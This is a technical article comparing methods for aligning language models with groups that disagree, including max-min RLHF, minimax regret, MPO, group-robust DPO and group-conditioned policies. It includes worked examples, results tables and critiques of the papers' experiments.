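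Algorithm 1 moves $p$ toward 1/3 from either side. At $p=0.5$, group 2 is worse off, so the next step shifts the policy toward B, while at $p=0.2$, group 1 is worse off and the step shifts it toward A. Near 1/3 the worst-off group keeps changing, so the steps must shrink for the policy to settle.

### Why the rewards need a common zero

Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change the comparisons they predict, but in this example it can decide the outcome. If we add 5 to both of group 2's rewards, they become 5 and 6. Group 2's expected reward is then at least 5 and group 1's is at most 2, so max-min always picks A, the response group 2 likes less.

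The zero point of a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt, and Algorithm 1 has no step that sets it. Training may therefore favor whichever group's reward model happens to give the lowest scores.

The developer can reasonably put the zero in several places, and they lead to different policies. Setting the reward of each group's least-liked response to zero gives the original rewards, and the policy writes A with probability 1/3. Setting each group's average reward under the reference model to zero makes that probability 1/2, if the reference model writes A and B equally often. Setting the reward of each group's favourite response to zero makes it 2/3. All three fit the annotators' choices equally well, so the developer has to decide what "badly off" should mean.

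Shifting each group's rewards so that its favourite option gets zero makes maximizing the smallest reward the same as minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the reward a group loses by not getting its favourite. Group 1's regret is $2-2p$ and group 2's is $p$. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=2/3$, where they are equal. Adding 5 to all of group 2's rewards changes neither regret.

Chidambaram and colleagues replace max-min reward with a rule based on regret, which is how much each group loses compared with its own best policy. Their practical version trains on all the comparisons and gives more weight to groups with larger regret. On simulated users built from opinion surveys in four countries, it reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. In the personality simulation, it reduced the largest regret from 4.14 to 3.44. They computed these regrets from the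 groups and policies that EM had learned, so clustering mistakes would also affect the scores.

Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. If we double group 2's rewards to 0 and 2, minimax regret picks A with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. Doubling also raises the predicted probability that group 2 chooses B from 73 to 88 per cent, so the comparisons determine a scale. But that scale measures how consistently a group chooses, which may have little to do with how much it cares. Careless annotation shrinks a group's learned rewards. If it halved group 2's, minimax regret would serve the group less, picking A with probability 4/5, while max-min with the least-liked response at zero would serve it more, picking A with probability 1/5.

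### Combining the groups' own best policies

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, fix the zero with a formula that also makes the max-min problem easier to solve. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization, replaces each group's reward with

$$\tilde r_u(x,y)=r_u(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r_u(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards on a prompt raises both terms equally, so the constant cancels. The subtracted term is $\beta\log Z_u(x)$ from the exact formula for the alignment gap, which leaves $\tilde r_u=\beta\log(\pi_u/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Here $\pi_u$ is again the best policy for group $u$ alone. Subtracting the KL penalty from the expected normalized reward then gives

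$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_u)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the group's alignment gap, so max-min on normalized rewards minimizes the largest alignment gap. This makes it a regret rule that includes the KL penalty. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling a group's rewards changes its best policy.

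The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' best policies:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\prod_u\pi_u(y\mid x)^{\lambda_u}}{Z(x,\lambda)},\qquad
Z(x,\lambda)=\sum_y\prod_u\pi_u(y\mid x)^{\lambda_u}.$$

To derive it, first write the largest gap as the largest weighted average of the gaps, over all weights λ. This average is linear in the weights and convex in the policy, so a minimax theorem lets us choose the policy after the weights without changing the answer. For fixed weights, writing out the logarithms gives

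$$\sum_u\lambda_u\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_u)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda)-\log Z(x,\lambda)$$

on each prompt. Only the first term on the right depends on π, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. The remaining loss is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x,\lambda)]$. The weights must make this loss as large as possible, so they minimize $\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x,\lambda)]$.

In the earlier film-review example with β = 1, the solution weights the positivity group's best policy at about 0.52 and the brevity group's at about 0.48. The resulting shared policy leaves both groups with the same gap of 0.35.

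Wang and colleagues find the weights by stochastic mirror descent, starting with equal weights. At each step, they draw a prompt and sample responses from the reference model (40 per prompt in their experiments) to estimate how $\log Z$ changes with each weight. They then multiply each weight by an exponential factor that lowers $\log Z$ and rescale the weights to sum to one. They average the weights over all steps to get the final weights. A group gains weight when its best policy rarely produces the responses that the combined policy often produces. The derivation requires a division by the reference model's probabilities that the printed algorithm omits, so an implementer should work from the derivation.

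This avoids reinforcement learning for the shared policy, but the developer needs a trained policy for every group and must keep them all in memory to generate text. The formula applies to whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so combining the policies' probabilities at each token only approximates it.

### Other rules for combining the groups

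In Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, the developer knows each annotator's group and chooses among utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of the groups' rewards, measured from a zero that the developer must choose. Here is how often four rules pick A in the two-response example, with equally large groups:

| Rule | Original rewards | Add 5 to group 2's rewards | Double group 2's rewards |
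|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | any probability |
| Max-min reward | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Nash welfare | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Maximizing the minimum reward requires the groups' rewards to share both a zero point and a scale. The average and minimax regret require only a shared scale, and Nash welfare requires only a shared zero point. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximize the average reward across types of user, but a group with large rewards can outweigh one with small rewards in that average.

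Zhong and colleagues also show why each group's rewards should stay separate until the developer applies a rule for combining them. Suppose half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so B can't be identified as the compromise from them. With separate rewards, Nash and egalitarian welfare both rank B above A and C.

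But this works only if the policy must always give the same response. Tossing a coin between A and C also gives each half an expected reward of 1/2, so the compromise and the coin toss score equally under the max-min objective, and the choice between them depends on the KL penalty. If the reference model writes all three responses equally often, max-min training leaves it unchanged, as pooled training would. A developer who wants a compromise within each response has to reward it explicitly, for example by taking the minimum over groups for each response before averaging.

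Leximin welfare refines max-min differently. Among policies with the same lowest group reward, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest reward, and so on. This helps when the worst-off group cannot gain more but others still can. It would not distinguish B from the coin toss, since each half expects the same reward from both.

The learned rewards are also less certain for small groups. Algorithm 2 refits each model only on its own group's comparisons, whereas Zhong and colleagues assume that all the groups' reward weights combine a few common directions, so each group's data helps estimate the other groups' rewards. They then choose the policy using a cautious estimate of welfare that allows for errors in the learned rewards. Max-min training could do the same, because underestimating a group's reward can make the wrong group look worst-off.

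A developer can also apply the worst-case rule without reward models. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a policy to minimize the highest DPO loss of any group. They increase a group's weight as its losses accumulate. They also add the group's label to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently, which a MaxMin-RLHF policy cannot do.

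The loss measures how badly the policy predicts a group's choices, so it avoids the problem of the zero. But a high loss can come from noisy choices rather than neglect. A group that splits 60 to 40 on every comparison has a loss of at least 0.67, even under a perfect model, while a group that splits 95 to 5 can get down to 0.20. Training may therefore keep giving weight to the noisier group after its loss can fall no further.

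Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise with the ordinary objective. One such compromise maximizes $(1-\alpha)$ times the average reward plus $\alpha$ times the lowest group reward. In the two-response example with the original rewards, this always picks A when α is below 1/3 and picks A with probability 1/3 when α is above 1/3. With a KL penalty, the policy would change gradually, but a developer should still try several values of α because a small change in α can change the policy a lot.

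## Testing the trained model on each group and against separate policies

With max-min training, GPT-2 wrote film reviews that were both very positive and short. In Chakraborty and colleagues' plots of average sentiment and length, the max-min policy balances the two better than the single-reward policy. But a review can easily be both positive and short, so a harder test would need groups whose preferences conflict.

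### Opposed preferences on a larger model

Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed preferences from Jang and colleagues. GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following a one-sentence instruction for each preference, such as choosing the response that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each preference had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For each pair, they fitted two reward models with EM and trained the policy with PPO, using 10,000 examples from an existing instruction dataset.

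The trained policies answered 50 prompts from the evaluation set of Koala, an earlier chat model. GPT-4 judged each answer against one from the original Tulu2-7B, once for each group's preference. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Preference | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school level | 57.50 | 56.00 | 55.11 |
| PhD level | 60.00 | 51.97 | 45.08 |
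| Concise | 54.50 | 53.73 | 53.96 |
| Very informative | 56.00 | 54.00 | 45.98 |
| Friendly | 57.78 | 55.85 | 56.00 |
| Unfriendly | 55.56 | 52.62 | 45.00 |

The ratios give the mix of users behind the single reward model. At 10:1, the first preference in each pair belongs to the majority.

The preprint reported an improvement of over 33 per cent for minority groups. This matches the PhD-level row, where 60.00 is 33 per cent more than 45.08, a gain of about 15 percentage points. The gain for the other two minority groups is about 10 points.

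Those gains may be due as much to the data as to the method. Max-min has only one set of results, and its training users appear to be split evenly between the groups, so training probably didn't involve learning a reward model from a small minority. The 1:1 column is therefore the fairer baseline. Against it, the PhD-level gain falls to 8 points, and the other five gains range from 0.8 to 2.9 points.

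With one verdict on each of 50 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has one of about 10. GPT-4 presumably gave more than one verdict on some prompts, since 50 verdicts cannot produce a win rate of 51.97 per cent, even if ties count as half. Extra verdicts reduce the noise from the judge's inconsistency, but not the noise from having only 50 prompts. Using the same prompts for both policies also helps somewhat, but gains of one to three points are still well within the noise.

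All six differences favour max-min, but each pair of win rates comes from one policy, so this is closer to three results than six. If the methods were equally good, max-min would still have the higher average in all three pairs one time in eight. A test with independent win rates would need about 800 prompts for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error.

The totals for each pair of win rates are more puzzling. If two groups wanted exact opposites and cared about nothing else, every win with one group would be a loss with the other, and their win rates would add up to 100. The 10:1 totals are close to that, at 100.2, 99.9 and 101.0, but the max-min totals are higher, at 117.5, 110.5 and 113.3.

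GPT-4 may have rewarded a general quality that both groups would value, or the policy may have written a different answer for each group. The preference instructions begin "Generate/Choose a response", so the policy may have received them too, not just the judge. If so, the experiment tested whether one model can follow two kinds of instruction, which is much easier than satisfying both groups with the same answer.

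GPT-4 was also both annotator and judge, so the results measure how well the policy learned GPT-4's idea of what each group wants. Real primary school pupils may want something else, and they would disagree with each other more.

### When the minority is small

Because the groups were balanced, these results did not show whether max-min training still works when the worst-off group supplies very little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares. The max-min policy served the minority, which preferred brevity, worse as its share fell. The minority approached parity with the majority only at a share of about 20 per cent.

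Their detailed figures come from two other tasks. In a variant of the film-review task, the majority wants short reviews, and the minority's score is 70 per cent sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. The other task uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20 per cent, but the majority otherwise wants brevity and the minority wants step-by-step Socratic explanations. The table gives the minority's average score under max-min training and under the researchers' own method, SharedRep-RLHF:

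| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, max-min | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true scoring rules, in place of learned rewards, gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and about 0.415 on maths.

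Mukherjee and colleagues blame the minority's reward model, which is trained only on that group's comparisons. With linear rewards, the bound on the model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Cutting a group's share from 20 to 1 per cent makes the bound about 4.5 times as large. Training may then optimise the policy for a score that no longer reflects what the group wants.

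SharedRep-RLHF adds a layer to the reward model that all the groups train together, followed by a small part for each group that weights the layer's outputs. A minority can then benefit from what the model learns about shared tastes from the majority's comparisons. This method suits the film-review variant well because both groups want brevity.

On the maths problems, SharedRep-RLHF did better than max-min at the three smallest minority shares but worse at 15 and 20 per cent. Max-min also did better with a 1 per cent minority than with a 5 or 10 per cent one, and SharedRep-RLHF did worse at 20 per cent than at 1 per cent. A shortage of minority data explains neither result. Differences between training runs may matter as much as the choice of method, so it makes sense to repeat the training before choosing.

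The theoretical error bound for the remedy is also too strong. It depends only on the total number of comparisons, so it would guarantee an accurate reward model even for a group that had supplied just one. One comparison is not enough to determine how a group weighs several shared traits, so the developer still needs enough data from each group to fit that group's own part of the model.

The estimate of how much data max-min training needs has a different flaw. It relies on a lemma that does not hold in general. According to the lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning the most varied responses. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy.

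### Max-min against other ways of combining groups

Wang and colleagues tested max-min training against MPO, their method of combining the groups' best policies without further reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B for three objectives (helpful, harmless and humorous), and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the results against the original model. The table gives each policy's lowest win rate across the three objectives:

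| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Max-min training | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Equal average of three policies' parameters | 44.8 | 50.0 |

The last row uses the parameter averaging of Rame and colleagues, which has no worst-case rule. It still matched or beat max-min training on the result for the worst-off group, which max-min training is meant to maximize.

This is a poor result for max-min training, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of its objective. Wang and colleagues used three ready-made reward models for max-min training and did not need EM because they specified the objectives in advance. They trained the policies for the other two methods directly on human comparisons. Max-min had its lowest win rates on helpfulness, and a weak reward model for that objective could explain the gap. The three objectives are also traits rather than groups of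 people, and the same user may well want all three.

In their smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on film reviews with a single reward, and the policy neglected sentiment, whereas GPT-2 had neglected brevity. A developer therefore can't assume in advance which preference single-reward training will neglect.

In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only reward scores to a central server. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared four ways to combine these scores: the minimum, the maximum, the average, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. They treated countries in Pew's global surveys as groups and trained Gemma-2B-it to predict how people in each country would answer. Each reward measures how closely the model's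 prediction matches an estimate of one country's answers, so rewards for all countries have the same scale and zero point. This avoids the comparability problem that affects learned rewards.

Srewa and colleagues found that the adaptive rule was consistently the fairest and its alignment scores were still competitive. But their fairness index measures only how equal the groups' rewards are. Two groups with rewards of 0.2 each get a perfect index of 1, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.9 get 0.92. The second outcome is better by the egalitarian standard of raising the lowest reward, so a higher index doesn't show that the worst-off group has gained.

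Their minimum rule also takes the lowest reward separately for each question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average. The sign is also worth checking before reusing the rule, because two of the six reward measures are defined as distances. Lower is better for a distance, so the minimum picks out the group that the model serves best.

### One shared policy or one for each group

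All these methods train a single policy for everyone. That seems an odd aim when some readers want primary-school explanations and others want PhD-level ones. A compromise may suit neither group, and a model given the reader's preference can write the version they want.

Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which a shared policy does worse than one that can differ by user type. Half the users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any shared policy has an average welfare of 1/2. The max-min policy is an even mix of A and B, which gives each half an expected welfare of 1/2, the most that any shared policy can give the worse-off half. A policy conditioned on the user's type can give everyone their preferred response, for an average welfare of 1.

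Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns a separate mix of responses for each group. Groups can overlap, so a user receives a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. In the coffee-rating study, one group contained all respondents, and five others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.12 under the untrained baseline, which had beaten both methods that trained one mix for everyone. GLHF also had the lowest distortion in every group.

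In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas. The worst-group figure was 1.07 for GLHF and at least 1.35 for the alternatives.

Neither study included MaxMin-RLHF. Both show that group-conditioned policies can beat shared policies trained on pooled comparisons, but those shared policies are a weaker baseline than MaxMin-RLHF when the measure is performance for the worst-served group. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. A developer with less informative groups should expect a smaller gain.

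There are still good reasons to want a shared policy. Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, such as a public notice or a statement on behalf of a committee. Bakker and colleagues' system drafted group statements, and writing a different one for each person would have defeated its purpose. A model also needs a default answer for users it knows nothing about.

GLHF also needs group membership during both training and use, but this may be unknown or private. Users can state their reading level in the prompt, but they may be much less willing to reveal their religion or politics, and a system that guesses will sometimes be wrong. If it guesses correctly for 80 per cent of users in the two-type example, average welfare rises to 0.8, but the other 20 per cent get nothing, whereas the shared policy would have given them an even chance of their favourite.

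### Disagreement within groups

Separate policies still treat everyone in a group alike. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that one person's preferences change with context. Dividing the groups more finely soon leaves too little data for each.

They propose training a small set of weighted reward models without defining any groups. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher should match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have 70 per cent of the weight. The dataset needn't identify the annotators, but it must contain several people's judgments of each pair.

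Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time, fitting each new model to the error that remains. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the annotators' splits better than any single model that predicts all annotators will choose the same response in each pair. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley–Terry model can predict a split, for example a 70 per cent preference for response A. Having several models is more useful when the developer trains policies, because a policy trained on one reward may write A almost every time, whereas policies trained on different rewards can preserve the minority's choice.

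Anonymous percentages don't show which preferences belong together. If half the annotators like short, casual answers, the other half like long, formal ones, and everyone cares more about length than tone, the two halves rank the four styles in opposite orders, so every comparison splits evenly. Two equally weighted reward models, one scoring short, formal answers highest and the other long, casual ones, could produce exactly the same splits. The set would be perfectly calibrated, even though no annotator likes either of those styles best.

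Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation, but it is serious for someone applying an egalitarian rule, because it leaves no real group whose welfare they can check. Some disagreement will be hidden within the groups that EM finds, but those groups at least consist of actual people.

### Preferences that may not deserve protection

The max-min objective protects every group regardless of what it wants, so a group that wants the model to confirm a false belief about vaccines gets the same protection as one that wants plainer language. Most of the training steps could even go to raising the first group's reward, because accurate answers would keep it the lowest. A few coordinated annotators could exploit this if EM assigned them to their own group.

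Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue more broadly against training AI on aggregated preferences. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but when they rate responses they often reward flattery and confident mistakes. Weighting every group's ratings fairly does not correct this. Kazeev and Phan want developers to make competence the objective, with factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints, and to accommodate different values only within those limits.

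A defender of max-min can accept the constraints. The developer would rule out policies that violate them, then choose the remaining policy whose lowest group reward is highest. But the group that wants false claims about vaccines could still have the lowest reward, and training would keep adjusting the model's tone and emphasis to please it. So the developer might also have to remove the comparisons that favor false claims before fitting that group's reward model.

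Somebody must then decide which comparisons to remove. Kazeev and Phan prefer external tests, such as forecasting scores for factual accuracy, to raters' approval. These tests work better for claims about vaccines than for disputes over which laws are just, and Kazeev and Phan treat such disputes as a separate problem. If the developer mistakes a minority's legitimate view for an error and removes its comparisons, max-min training can no longer protect that minority.
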